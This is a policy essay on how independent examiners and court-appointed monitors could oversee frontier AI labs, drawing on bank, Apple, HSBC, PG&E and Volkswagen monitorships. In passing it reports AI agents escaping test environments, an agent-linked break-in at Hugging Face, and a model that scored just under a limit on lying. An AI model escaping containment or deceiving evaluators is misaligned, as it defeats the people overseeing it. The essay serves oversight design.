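A public body could choose a lab's examiner, as New York's regulator did for Standard Chartered. The AI office that New York is creating under the RAISE Act could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each large developer. A lottery would be less useful than it was in Gujarat, because a lab might have only four or five credible evaluators to draw from, and perhaps two after the office excluded those with conflicts of interest. An official who chose openly and gave reasons would probably do as well. Anthropic has a weaker version of this arrangement, in which the company selects its reviewers but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

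The office could pay the examiner with money from a levy on large developers. The fee has to be large enough for a substantive investigation. METR's OpenAI investigation needed about $400,000 worth of computing alone, so a fee of $100,000 would pay for little more than an examination of documents.

Fixed fees also guard against the opposite bias, because an examiner who charges by the hour earns more by finding more to examine. Standard Chartered's monitor got two more years of work after it reported failures. The failures were real, but a company will suspect an examiner in that position of seeking more work. Apple complained about its monitor's fees within weeks of the appointment. A fixed price might tempt an examiner to stop early, so the office would need a reserve for unexpected problems and the power to approve extra work.

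AI evaluators depend on labs for access as well as payment. METR took no fee for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but it could not have done the work without OpenAI's transcripts. An evaluator funded entirely by donors may still need to see new models early for its research, and a lab that disliked its report could give it later or more limited access next time without breaking any contract.

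A central pool of money would not solve this problem. Access has to come with the appointment, so that any examiner the office names gets the same models, logs and interviews for a fixed term. The lab should have to justify any refusal to the office in writing. Evaluators that work with several labs also depend less on any one of them, although rival labs might all prefer a lenient examiner.

Rotating examiners frequently would waste scarce expertise, because a new team needs months to learn a lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has much to learn about a client. An examiner could serve a single term of about three years, which the lab could neither cut short nor renew. That would give the examiner time to learn the systems and no reason to hope for another contract.

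A ban on other work for the same lab would matter more. Promontory had worked for Standard Chartered since at least 2007 and stood to lose future business. The Justice Department bars monitors from working for the company in the two years before and after a monitorship, which is a reasonable model for firms that examine labs. A similar ban on every individual who once worked at any lab would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. For individuals, it would be enough to bar them from examining a former employer and from joining a lab soon after examining it.

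A second team could spot-check the examiner by repeating a random fifth of its tests. If the examiner had invented the results of ten independent tests, there would be only about an 11 percent chance (0.8 to the power of 10) that none of them would be repeated. The second team should not compete with the examiner for appointments, so a government testing body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be a natural choice.

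Repeating a test is harder with an AI model than with a chimney. The lab would have to preserve the exact model and its settings, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack before METR arrived. Two honest teams may also get different results, because a model's measured ability depends on how skillfully the testers draw it out. A single discrepancy would need an explanation, and repeated errors in the lab's favor would be evidence of bias.

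Labs could immediately copy the rules in New York's settlement with Deloitte, even while they still choose and pay their own reviewers. Under the settlement, a consultant's final report must list everyone at the bank who commented substantively on the drafts. The consultant and the bank must keep a record of recommendations the bank did not adopt and give it to the regulator. The consultant must also report material disagreements and meet the regulator at least monthly, without the bank if the regulator chooses. Under such rules, the regulator could have asked Promontory why a timeline had disappeared. A lab that commissions a voluntary review has no regulator to receive these records, so it would have to publish them or give them to directors who had no part in the release.

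## Disputes over what a monitor may look at and publish

A regulator or judge can choose an independent monitor, but the company still controls the documents, the staff and the computers. Apple argued with its court-appointed monitor over whom he could interview, what he could investigate and how much he could charge. The rulings that followed are a good guide to what a judge could let a monitor do at an AI lab.

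### Apple's monitor

In July 2013, Judge Denise Cote found after a trial that Apple had helped five publishers conspire to raise e-book prices. The Justice Department and a group of states asked for a monitor to check Apple's compliance with her judgment for ten years. Cote recounts in *United States of America v. Apple Inc., et al* (2014) that she would have preferred no monitor. She invited Apple to show that it was reforming itself, but it offered too little.

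She then gave the monitor a much narrower job than the plaintiffs wanted. He would serve for two years, with possible extensions, and assess only Apple's antitrust policies and training. She thought checking Apple's compliance with the whole judgment could be "very expensive and intrusive".

Within that job, the monitor could copy any document and interview anyone at Apple on reasonable notice, though they could have a lawyer present. If he came across evidence of a violation, he had to report it to the Justice Department and leave the investigation to others. Apple had ten days to object to anything he did, first to the plaintiffs and then to the judge.

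On October 16, 2013, Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer who had worked on four earlier monitorships. Bromwich was not an antitrust specialist, so he brought one in. He proposed to charge $1,100 an hour for himself, plus a 15 percent administrative fee, and $1,025 an hour for the specialist. Apple offered $800 for Bromwich and $700 for the specialist.

*United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), the Second Circuit appeals court's later ruling on the monitorship, notes that the monitor billed $138,432 for his first two weeks. Apple had to pay him, but the plaintiffs, who had nominated him, approved his terms. The court called this arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". Apple could either put up with his conduct or make complaints that threatened the income of someone who worked for the judge.

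Bromwich also wanted to meet directors and executives within weeks. Apple replied that he was supposed to review its policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, so interviews before then would be premature and disruptive. Bromwich then wrote to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, and later to the whole board, urging a relationship "unfiltered through outside counsel". By mid-January he had received 303 pages of documents and interviewed 11 people, seven of them lawyers, for a total of 13 hours.

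A monitor who sees only what the lawyers pass on will learn little about how a company works. But Apple was still appealing the verdict, and it was entitled to have its lawyers deal with an agent of the court. Unlike Apple, the companies Bromwich had monitored before had all agreed to it in settlements.

### How the courts limited his reach

In December 2013, Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship. Bromwich responded with a declaration defending his conduct. The plaintiffs filed it with their own brief, and Apple then asked Cote to disqualify him for taking sides.

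Cote refused both requests in January 2014. She ruled that courts had long let monitors conduct interviews and request documents, and that a monitor limited to "company-vetted documents" would be of little use. The 90 days were meant to give Apple time to improve its policies, and Bromwich could start work before they ended. She sent the fee dispute to another judge for mediation, and Bromwich's rate later fell to $1,000 an hour. She had already dropped a proposal for him to brief her privately every month, because Apple objected.

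Apple appealed, and in February 2014 the Second Circuit let the monitorship continue, relying on the plaintiffs' agreement that Bromwich's mandate was narrow. He could assess whether Apple's compliance program was appropriate and how Apple explained it to staff, but he could not investigate whether staff were obeying the law. He could ask for documents and interviews only if they were relevant to that assessment.

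In May 2015, the Second Circuit upheld Cote's refusal to disqualify the monitor. The panel called it "remarkable" that an arm of the court had helped one side argue a motion, but found too little in the limited record to overrule her. It also said that the monitor must respect Apple's right to counsel. Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but added that Apple had "largely sat on its hands" instead of using the quick procedure for objections. Apple had not told Cote of its complaint about the 90 days until they were nearly over.

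The relationship stayed difficult, but Bromwich conducted more than 100 interviews and made more than 100 recommendations. Apple adopted almost all of the recommendations. In a joint letter to the judge, neither side asked her to extend his term (Sutton, Lipman, Nielsen and colleagues, 2015, *United States v. Apple Inc., et al*). The plaintiffs said Apple's resistance had taken up much of his time, while Apple said it had asserted its rights in good faith. Judge Cote let the term expire that October, writing that he had "ably performed a significant public service in a difficult environment" (Cote, 2015, *United States of America v. Apple Inc., et al*).

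Under the rule from the Apple case, a monitor may see whatever is relevant to the task in the court's order, and nothing else. A monitor at OpenAI with a task as narrow as Bromwich's could read the lab's rules for containing its agents during tests and ask staff about their training, but could not investigate the most important question, which is whether any agents had escaped. A judge who wants a monitor to check whether a lab is keeping its commitments has to put that task in the order.

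### The investigator a court could not impose

Apple relied heavily on an earlier case in which a monitor had gone much further. The case concerned land and money that the US government manages in trust for individual Native Americans. In 1999, a federal judge in Washington found that officials had breached their duties as trustees. In April 2001, with the government's consent, the judge appointed Joseph Kieffer to monitor the Interior Department's reforms for at least a year.

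Ginsburg's appeals court opinion in *Cobell v. Norton* (2003) compares Kieffer to an internal investigator who reported to the trial judge instead of the head of the department. Kieffer could examine anything he considered relevant to the reforms and speak privately with officials. He attended many internal meetings, including a heated one at which he tried to get feuding officials to work together. After his unflattering reports, the judge tried Interior Secretary Gale Norton for contempt and found her in contempt.

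Near the end of Kieffer's first year, the department asked for a narrower mandate. The judge reappointed him without accepting all of the department's conditions, and later also made him a special master, a judicial officer who would manage the exchange of evidence.

The appeals court reversed both decisions. It held that a judge may not give a monitor an "investigative, quasi-inquisitorial, quasi-prosecutorial role" if a party has a serious reason to object. Kieffer also had no detailed order to enforce, because the judge had sent the problem back to the department to fix. And he could not serve as a special master, because he had already formed opinions about the case, partly from private conversations.

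Ginsburg contrasted this with *Ruiz v. Estelle*, in which another appeals court had approved a special master for Texas prisons. He had unlimited access to the prisons and their records and could interview staff and inmates in confidence. But he could only check compliance with the judge's order, not tell prison managers how to comply.

*Cobell* gives companies only limited support. The court called its holding narrow and was partly concerned about a judge's agent interfering in another branch of government, an objection an AI lab could not raise. Cote also noted that the opinion had discussed the Texas master's access with approval.

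A detailed order makes a monitor's deep access to an AI lab easier to defend. If a judge orders OpenAI to keep agents off the internet during cyber tests, a monitor can reasonably demand the test environment, the logs and the model. If the order only tells OpenAI to improve its safety, the same demands would look more like Kieffer's open-ended inquiry. *Cobell* also suggests that a monitor who has spent months in private conversation with engineers should give evidence about a breach and let the judge rule on it.

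### Models, secrets and staff at an AI lab

A monitor who checks an AI lab's tests needs access to unreleased models. A monitor who could test only OpenAI's released models, for example, would have missed the main model in the attack on Hugging Face. The lab has strong reason to protect unreleased models from theft, but the monitor can test them on the lab's own computers without taking copies.

Training secrets are usually less relevant. A monitor doesn't need to know how a lab trained an agent to establish whether it escaped, and under the Apple rule, the lab could reasonably refuse to explain its methods. The lab would have a weaker case for refusing if the question were whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, because the best evidence is its own record of progress, even though that record is valuable to competitors.

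The lab can fairly ask for background checks on anyone who sees this material, and it should be able to object to a candidate with ties to a competitor. Cote let Apple object to the plaintiffs' two candidates, whose names the plaintiffs submitted privately to protect the candidates' reputations. But a lab that ran the checks itself could keep an unwelcome examiner waiting for months. A judge could avoid this by having a government body complete the checks by a fixed date.

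The judge should also write the confidentiality rules. Bromwich refused to sign the agreement Apple drafted, partly because it might have prevented Cote from hearing disputes. If the rules are part of the court's order, the judge can punish a leak, and the lab has less reason to insist on its own contract.

Interviews are more delicate. An engineer may be personally at risk and want a lawyer, and the company has a right to legal advice too. But an engineer is unlikely to volunteer that a manager ignored a warning when the company's lawyer is present. An order could let employees choose to speak with the company's lawyer present, with their own lawyer, or alone and in confidence, as staff could in the Texas prisons.

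Attorney-client privilege may be the hardest limit to remove. In their part of the letter by Sutton and colleagues, the plaintiffs wrote that privilege kept Bromwich from fully evaluating how Apple complied in practice. They were somewhat reassured that Apple's antitrust compliance officer, an employee, did not face that limit and would stay after Bromwich left. A lab whose lawyers ran every incident investigation could withhold much of the analysis. Privilege matters to a company like OpenAI, which is being sued and needs to discuss its mistakes frankly with its lawyers.

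Attorney-client privilege protects what people tell their lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a lab could not use it to hide a test log. A federal judge can also order that disclosing a document in one lawsuit does not waive a company's privilege in others. Such an order would make it safer for a lab to show its monitor more than required.

### Companies with nowhere to complain

Apple could take its complaints to a judge, but companies that accepted monitors in settlements with prosecutors were often unsure whom to ask. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed 13 of these companies, and eight had concerns about their monitors (Larence 2009, *Corporate Crime*, GAO testimony).

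One company said that its monitor had 20 to 30 lawyers billing it each day. The lawyers had even attended a meeting about community service, although the case concerned securities fraud. Another company complained that its monitor had done too little. For two years, he sent prosecutors none of the required twice-yearly reports, and his first report had numerous errors that the company had no time to correct.

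Three of the eight companies did not know they could take such problems to the Justice Department, and three more knew but feared repercussions. A senior official told GAO that companies often raised problems without such fears, although he knew of none that had complained to his own office about a monitor. He also conceded that the department could not force a monitor to file a report, because the monitor's contract was with the company.

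Few companies could dismiss a monitor either. Of 13 companies that answered a survey, seven had contracts with no termination clause, and three had contracts that prohibited termination. These samples are small, and companies have a motive to complain about their monitors. But nine of the 13 thought the total fees were reasonable, which suggests they were not simply hostile.

The US Justice Department responded to GAO in May 2010 by telling prosecutors that each agreement should explain the department's role in disputes between the company and the monitor, according to GAO's web page tracking the recommendations from *Corporate Crime* (2009). That is a sensible minimum, but an AI lab and its monitor would also need quick answers. A ruling that takes two months would not help a monitor who needs access to a model the lab plans to release in two weeks.

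The agreement or order could name someone to settle such disputes within days, and require the lab to preserve the model and its logs until the dispute is settled. It should also protect reasonable objections, as Galeotti's memo does. Otherwise, a lab might let its monitor exceed the mandate for fear of antagonizing the prosecutor.

### Why HSBC's report stayed secret

The bank HSBC had a monitor for five years, but the public has learned little of what he found. In 2012, HSBC admitted to failures that let $881 million in drug money pass through its American subsidiary, and to handling payments that violated US sanctions. It forfeited $1.256 billion and signed a deferred prosecution agreement. As is usual in such agreements, the monitor's reports were supposed to remain private.

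The long delay before any trial needed approval from the trial judge, John Gleeson, who decided that he could also approve or reject the agreement itself and supervise how the parties carried it out. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017), he required quarterly updates, and in April 2015 prosecutors summarized the monitor's latest findings for him. The monitor had found that HSBC was acting in good faith and making meaningful progress, but was moving too slowly in some areas and had a lot of work left to put its written policies into practice. The monitor had also found that senior managers in one line of business had not cooperated properly with the bank's internal compliance reviews.

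Gleeson ordered the government to give him the monitor's full report. It was 1,000 pages long, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*. Hubert Dean Moore, a mortgage customer who had filed a complaint against the bank, then asked to see it. Gleeson agreed to release a redacted version and keep five of its six appendices sealed.

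HSBC and the government both appealed. The government had argued that publication would make the monitor less effective and show criminals where the bank was weak. Both concerns are serious, because employees may say less if they expect their words to be published, and a bank cannot fix every weakness before a report comes out.

The Second Circuit reversed Gleeson's order in July 2017 without deciding whether his redactions would have been enough. It reasoned that the public has a presumptive right to see a document filed in court only if it helps the court do its work. Gleeson could only check that the agreement was a genuine chance for HSBC to show good conduct, and rule on motions and disputes. Without evidence of misconduct by the prosecutors, he could not supervise them, so a report written to help them decide whether to prosecute was not a court document.

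The agreement expired in December 2017, and prosecutors moved to drop the charges. The public could not check that decision against the monitor's reports, although the University of Virginia article says that HSBC itself had disclosed serious problems the monitor found. The court left open a Freedom of Information Act request to the Justice Department, but did not say whether one would succeed.

The result might have been different under a consent decree. The Second Circuit said this case differed from two of its earlier ones, about a corrupt union and a county's jails, where it had treated monitoring reports as court documents because the judge had a role in enforcing the settlement. Apple's monitor also reported to a judge, and the public could read a "non-confidential version" of his last report on the court's docket (Bromwich, 2015, *United States v. Apple, Inc., et al*).

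If an AI lab settled with federal prosecutors, its monitor's reports would probably stay secret unless the agreement provided for publication. If California won an order against OpenAI and the monitor reported to the judge, the public would have a much better claim to read the reports, because California's rules on sealing presume that court records are open.

A lab would have reasons much like HSBC's to ask for redactions. The monitor could still publish which commitments it checked, whether the lab kept each one, and what kind of evidence it had to leave out. Details of a weakness could stay sealed until the lab had repaired it, and the judge could set a date to ask whether the repair was done.

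## Whether companies behave better under a monitor

Most monitors' reports stay secret, as HSBC's did, so researchers can rarely compare what a monitor found with what the company did next. But they can compare how many penalties government agencies impose on companies with and without monitors. Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) did this for American corporate settlements in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, which they believe is the first statistical study of whether monitors reduce later violations.

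### Companies with and without a monitor

Gallo and colleagues collected 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department made with listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Prosecutors required a monitor in 59 of them, or 31 percent. Foreign bribery was the most common offense, accounting for about a third of the agreements and nearly half of the monitorships.

The researchers measured later conduct with Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from 47 federal agencies that the nonprofit Good Jobs First maintains. They counted violations of every kind, so a bank given a monitor for bribery could add to its count by breaking employment law. Employment and environmental cases made up 62 percent of violations. Companies had a mean of 46 violations over 20 years and a median of 20.

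Gallo and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in violations at companies with monitors and subtracts the change at companies that settled without one. They needed the comparison group because a company that has just settled with prosecutors is probably careful for a while anyway. If violations fell by 30 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, the estimated effect of monitors would be roughly the 20-point difference. This works only if violations in both groups would have followed the same trend without monitors. The two groups' trends did look similar in the six years before the settlements.

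While the monitor was on site, companies had 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than the comparison group's record would predict. After the monitor left, the researchers found no significant difference and concluded that violations had returned to their earlier levels.

They translate the reduction into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company by applying the percentages to the average of 46 violations, which covers 20 years. But the average monitorship lasted 31 months. At the average rate, a company would have about six violations in that time, so a monitor would prevent one or perhaps two.

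The return to earlier levels may also have been incomplete. The estimates for the years after the monitor left were still slightly negative, which would mean a small lasting benefit, but they were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Whether the monitor caused the improvement

Gallo and colleagues found that prosecutors were more likely to assign a monitor when the company paid a larger penalty or had to change its board, and less likely when it had reported its own misconduct or had more independent directors. Companies with monitors therefore tended to start out in worse trouble.

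The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing companies that were more alike. The result held each time, although it was statistically weaker when they matched settlements by their wording.

| Comparison | Reduction in violations while the monitor was on site |
|---|---|
| All companies | 18–25% |
| Companies matched on size, penalty, independent directors, self-reporting and required board changes | 23–25% |
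| Companies without monitors, reweighted to resemble those with monitors | 25–32% |
| Companies whose settlements imposed similarly worded compliance duties | 18–19% |

They also calculated that unmeasured differences between the groups would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain away the result. It helps that some of the variation was political, since administrations differed in their attitudes to monitors.

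Still, matching may not remove the effect of the threat of prosecution. A company with a monitor has usually done something more serious, so it may have more to fear if prosecutors revive the case. That threat ends at about the same time as the monitorship, so if a company behaves well and then relapses, researchers can't tell whether it was responding to the monitor or to the threat. Matching on the size of the penalty solves part of this problem, but prosecutors also know things about a company that aren't in any database.

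Recorded violations may also fall because regulators look less closely at a company that already has a monitor. Gallo and colleagues tested this by counting inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency and found no significant fall. But among companies that the agency inspected at all, their best estimate was that inspections dropped by roughly a fifth during the monitorship. That drop is about as large as the fall in violations, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The test is therefore weak evidence against this explanation, especially since it covers only one agency. On the other hand, a monitor may uncover violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which would make the true improvement larger than measured.

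The sample also leaves out private companies and monitors appointed as part of guilty pleas, and it contains no monitors imposed by a judge after a trial. If California won its case against OpenAI and the judge appointed a monitor, the study would be only indirect evidence of what to expect.

### Costs and lasting effects

To find out how monitors reduced violations, the researchers measured how often executives used language related to ethics and compliance when answering questions on calls with investors. They identified this language using software that groups words by the contexts in which they appear. Its use rose by 24 to 28 percent at companies with monitors, relative to the others.

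In Gallo and colleagues' table, the estimate of this improvement is about as large after the monitor left as before, but so much less precise that they could not rule out zero. They conclude that the improvement disappeared, but it would be fairer to say that nobody knows whether it lasted.

The effect on language lasted longer when the monitor had done the job before or served a longer term. This is the study's main support for choosing experienced monitors and setting longer terms, but it is weak. The comparison covers only companies with monitors, and the results are borderline significant. Neither characteristic had a detectable effect on violations, so executives may just have learned to talk about compliance.

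The researchers estimate that a monitorship, including the monitor's team, costs $30 million to $50 million on average, or about 2 percent of the average company's net income. The monitor alone charges $1,500 to $2,000 an hour.

Monitors may also do a larger, less visible harm by discouraging innovation. Companies with monitors spent less on research during the monitorship than the comparison group did. After it ended, they applied for fewer patents, and the estimated value of their patents was 56 percent lower than expected from the comparison. These results are also of borderline statistical significance. The researchers suggest that companies under a monitor avoid risky projects. Some people would welcome slower work on more capable models at an AI lab, but cautious managers might also cut experimental safety research.

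### PG&E's five years on probation

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies power to 16 million people in Northern California, committed 84 counts of manslaughter while it had a monitor. One of its gas pipelines had exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. In 2016, a federal jury convicted the company of six felonies, including obstructing the investigation. The court put it on probation for five years from January 2017 and required it to have a monitor.

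The monitor's original job was to check gas safety and the company's ethics program. In November 2018, PG&E's electrical equipment started the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise, and the company later pleaded guilty to the manslaughter charges. The court extended the monitor's work to wildfires only around the time of the fire, and his team began most of that work in early 2019. The fire is therefore evidence that a narrow mandate is dangerous, not that the monitor inspected the power lines poorly.

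The monitor, Mark Filip, issued his final report in November 2021. It is attached to the *Prepared Testimony of Thomas Long and Sylvie Ashford* (2024), from a dispute over the company's rates. Filip found significant improvement in the areas he was first asked to examine. No gas pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since San Bruno, although some reforms had begun before he arrived. The ethics program met federal guidelines, but many longtime employees still doubted that managers wanted to hear bad news.

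Filip called the company's progress on wildfires inadequate, although PG&E had met most of its targets. His team also made unannounced inspections of the trees along power lines. In summer 2019, more than half of the stretches they inspected fell short of PG&E's own standard for its enhanced tree-clearing program. The company rewrote its instructions and retrained its workers, and by 2021, 99.5 percent of the trees that could hit a line in those areas complied.

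Yet PG&E's equipment was linked to at least one catastrophic fire every year from 2017 to 2021. Part of the explanation is that 99.5 percent still left 154 problems along about 200 miles of line, and a single tree can start a fire.

PG&E had also been clearing the wrong trees first. The Los Angeles Times' *PG&E didn’t prioritize meaningfully reducing fire risk, monitor says* (2020) reports that the company, pushing to meet its inspection targets, had counted stretches of line with few or no trees. Filip told the judge that PG&E had apparently put those targets ahead of "the most meaningful wildfire risk reduction". That fall, the company created a committee to send crews to the most dangerous areas first, and Filip later reported that it had corrected its priorities. This is probably the best evidence that the monitor made a difference on wildfires, which he did by examining more than the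 numbers the company reported.

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who supervised the probation, was much harsher. In *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E’s Probation* (2022), he wrote of the court's attempt to rehabilitate PG&E, "I must acknowledge failure". By his count, the company had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation, killing 113 people and burning almost 24,000 structures.

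PG&E blamed much of the danger on a changing climate. In its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), it told the court that high fire-threat areas had grown from about 15 percent of its territory in 2012 to more than half. It had spent around $12 billion on wildfire safety in five years. Alsup replied that drought and heat were reasons to take more care.

Nobody can know how many fires there would have been without a monitor, and a drier landscape would have made any utility's record worse. But by Alsup's account, while both a monitor and a judge were watching, PG&E weakened a safety measure that had worked, which is harder to excuse. In 2019, the company turned off threatened lines before windstorms, and none of its local distribution lines started a fire that season. After customers complained about the outages, it relaxed its criteria for turning off lines. The next year, a tree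 fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. Claims Journal's *PG&E’s Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries* (2022) notes that PG&E denied any criminal wrongdoing in that fire.

The probation ended on schedule in January 2022. Alsup doubted that he could legally extend it beyond five years, and federal prosecutors did not ask him to. But PG&E remained under outside monitoring. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had already required the company's shareholders to fund a new safety monitor, who will stay through 2027. Several counties also obtained monitors through court judgments in 2022. One of these monitors was still finding deficiencies in its second year, according to FEP's *Sonoma Second Annual Compliance Report* (2024).

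### Volkswagen's certificate

Formally, Volkswagen's monitorship ended much better. The company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and accepted a monitor for three years. The monitor, former deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, certified its compliance program in September 2020.

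His job went beyond checking procedures. In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Veronica Root Martinez calls the case a leading example of a monitorship that tried to change a company's culture. The monitorship covered governance, how staff reported problems, leaders' accountability and the company's openness.

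The certificate is useful evidence that Volkswagen built what it had promised to build, but much weaker evidence that people at the company behaved differently. Thompson issued it at the end of his term, so it cannot show whether any change lasted after he left. PG&E's experience is a reason for caution, because Filip also approved of that company's ethics program in the same report in which he described its wildfire work as inadequate.

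### How to measure a monitor's success

Haugh and Chen complained in 2025 that monitorships have no agreed definition of success. Their example, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, is the medical device maker Zimmer, which John Ashcroft's firm monitored after an investigation into kickbacks to doctors. A few years later, Zimmer needed another monitor because it had bribed foreign officials, and it then violated the settlement in the bribery case. Without a measure of how Zimmer behaved before and after Ashcroft's work, it is hard to know whether he improved anything.

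Haugh and Chen propose treating a monitorship more like an experiment. The monitor would measure employees' conduct, introduce a change and then measure again. A federal Office of Monitorships would collect the results and develop common methods, so that each monitor could build on earlier work. They also want to pay monitors for proven results rather than by the hour.

The first two ideas are sensible, but the third is risky because a monitor who earns more when the company improves has a reason to find improvement. Rewarding accuracy is safer. The pollution auditors in Gujarat earned bonuses for accurate readings, whether or not the factory was clean. If monitors earn more for good results, someone else should measure those results.

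Root Martinez (2026) is more concerned that monitors are still mostly lawyers and former prosecutors, even when the company failed at engineering or management. Gallo and colleagues found that 72 percent of the monitors they could identify had been prosecutors. A former prosecutor can run an investigation but may not know which measurements of a technical system are meaningful.

Jennings (2021), in *Follow-up Enforcement*, proposes changing what a company gets in return for promising reforms. At present, prosecutors reduce the company's penalty when they settle, in the hope that the reforms will prevent new violations. The company keeps the discount even if the reforms fail, unless prosecutors later try to take it back, which they seldom do. Jennings cites the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that of 38 companies that faced another criminal case after such a settlement, only seven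 suffered consequences for breaching the original agreement.

Under Jennings's alternative, the company and the government would agree on objectives, the company would carry out its reforms, and the government would give credit only for results the company could demonstrate. If Gallo and colleagues are right that the benefit fades, a company will look its best on the monitor's last day, so an assessment a year or two later would be a much better test.

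### Counting breaches at an AI lab

Gallo and colleagues could detect an improvement because they had thousands of violations at many companies. There are only a few large AI labs, and each might breach its safety framework a couple of times a year. A lab that averaged two breaches a year would average six over a three-year monitorship. Even if its behavior did not change, it would have about a 29 percent chance of four or fewer. A reduction of 25 percent, the top of the range for the full sample, would therefore be undetectable.

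The count would also treat very different failures alike, so a lab that started publishing its reports on time could have a quarter fewer breaches even if its safeguards against biological weapons got worse.

A regulator also couldn't just wait to see whether a disaster happened. A lab with a 10 percent chance of a disastrous failure each year would have a 73 percent chance of going three years without one. Jennings's proposal works for results that people can observe within a few years, but a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a lab is safe.

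That leaves smaller, more frequent events, such as agents escaping from test environments. A lab could go wrong with these in the same way PG&E did with its trees. A lab with a target of monitoring 99 percent of its agents' work could meet it and still leave out tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The monitor should therefore choose which tests to inspect, give the lab no notice, and inspect the most dangerous ones most often.

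The monitor should also define an incident before counting begins. California and OpenAI have already published very different counts of how often OpenAI lost control of its agents. A rising count in the first year may be good news if the monitor is finding incidents the lab used to miss. It would help to record separately how many incidents the lab found itself and how quickly it responded.

Comparisons over time are difficult because the models keep changing. A lab has to contain increasingly capable agents, much as PG&E had to protect its lines in an increasingly dry landscape, so escapes could become more common even while the safeguards improve. A monitor could separate the effect of better safeguards from that of more capable models by keeping an old model and testing it against each new version of the safeguards. If the old model escapes less often but the newest one escapes more often,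 the safeguards are improving too slowly.

A temporary improvement is still worth having, particularly if it covers a dangerous period. But the danger at an AI lab will probably be greater when a three-year monitorship ends than when it began, because the models will be more capable. If the lab behaves well only while it is monitored, someone will have to replace the monitor when the term ends, as California did at PG&E.

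## Who has the last word when the wording is unclear

To judge whether a lab has broken a commitment, someone must first decide what the lab promised. The person applying a rule with only one sensible meaning has little choice, but when a rule has two, whoever chooses between them can settle the case before looking at any evidence.

At AI labs, the person who decides what unclear wording means usually works for the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model. According to OpenAI, its chief executive or his designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decisions about releases, though the board may reverse those decisions. Vague wording therefore gives executives more freedom without anyone having to grant it openly.

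Precise wording has a drawback too, because companies can aim just inside the limit. Gallagher reports that after xAI set a 50 percent limit on lying in a test of honesty, it released a model that scored 49 percent. But outsiders could at least check that number.

### Four rules for reading a framework

Courts have long experience with unclear documents, but they developed their rules for other kinds of text. A framework isn't quite a contract, because no other party signs it. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its framework but doesn't specify how judges should interpret it. Judges would have to borrow a rule from another area of law, and their choice would affect how labs write their next frameworks.

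A judge could ask what the lab meant. California's Civil Code requires courts to interpret a contract according to what the parties intended when they made it. Courts look for expressed intentions, not private ones, so a lab would need evidence from before the dispute, such as drafts or staff training. This rule encourages candor, since a lab can admit that a sentence is confusing and then show what it meant. But it gives the lab little reason to write clearly, and the lab holds nearly all the evidence.

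Another rule is to follow the plain meaning of the words. Under the same code, clear and explicit language governs, and courts read the whole document so that every part has some effect. Outsiders can apply this rule without seeing any drafts. Labs would write more carefully if they expected the rule to apply, though they would probably also add more qualifiers. But the rule can hold a company to a drafting mistake that does nothing for safety.

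If doubt remains, California courts read the wording against whoever caused the uncertainty. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, and policyholders often rely on it against insurers. The rule gives labs the strongest reason to fix unclear text before a release, but once a dispute had begun, it would penalize them for admitting that their wording was unclear. OpenAI might have lost the case by admitting that its clause on misalignment safeguards was "ambiguous". A lab could also protect itself by replacing "we will" with "we may", which is clear but commits the lab to almost nothing.

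A judge could defer to any reasonable reading by the company. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court allowed such deference to federal agencies interpreting their own regulations, but only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's expertise and considered judgment, not a "convenient litigating position."

Employee benefit plans are a closer parallel, because a company often interprets a plan that it also pays for. Under *Firestone v. Bruch* (1989), courts defer to the plan's administrator only if the plan gives the administrator discretion to interpret it, and they take conflicts of interest into account. OpenAI has expressly reserved the right to decide which models its framework covers, but not what every safeguard means.

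Deferring to a lab's reasonable reading of its own commitments would make labs more willing to publish detailed promises, since a slip would rarely count against them. But it would also reward vagueness, because a sentence that can reasonably be read in more ways permits more conduct.

An order of steps like California's would suit safety frameworks. An examiner would start with the words and the whole document, then consider evidence of what the company meant at the time, and resolve any remaining doubt against the company. Deferring to the company makes most sense for technical terms, such as what counts as a "hardened" target, where its engineers may know more than the examiner.

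### OpenAI's clause in context

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether every model with High cyber capability needs misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, or only those that also have long-range autonomy. Other parts of the Preparedness Framework support both readings.

OpenAI can point out that the disputed requirement is in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". A reader might therefore match each safeguard to a risk described beside it. The only risk there from a misaligned model involves long-range autonomy. In a separate table, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy in models with High capability. That entry would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating always required those safeguards.

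The accusers' best evidence is in an appendix, where OpenAI lists several claims it could make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which would have little purpose if models without autonomy were already exempt. It can't easily have been meant for other risks either, because cybersecurity is the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025.

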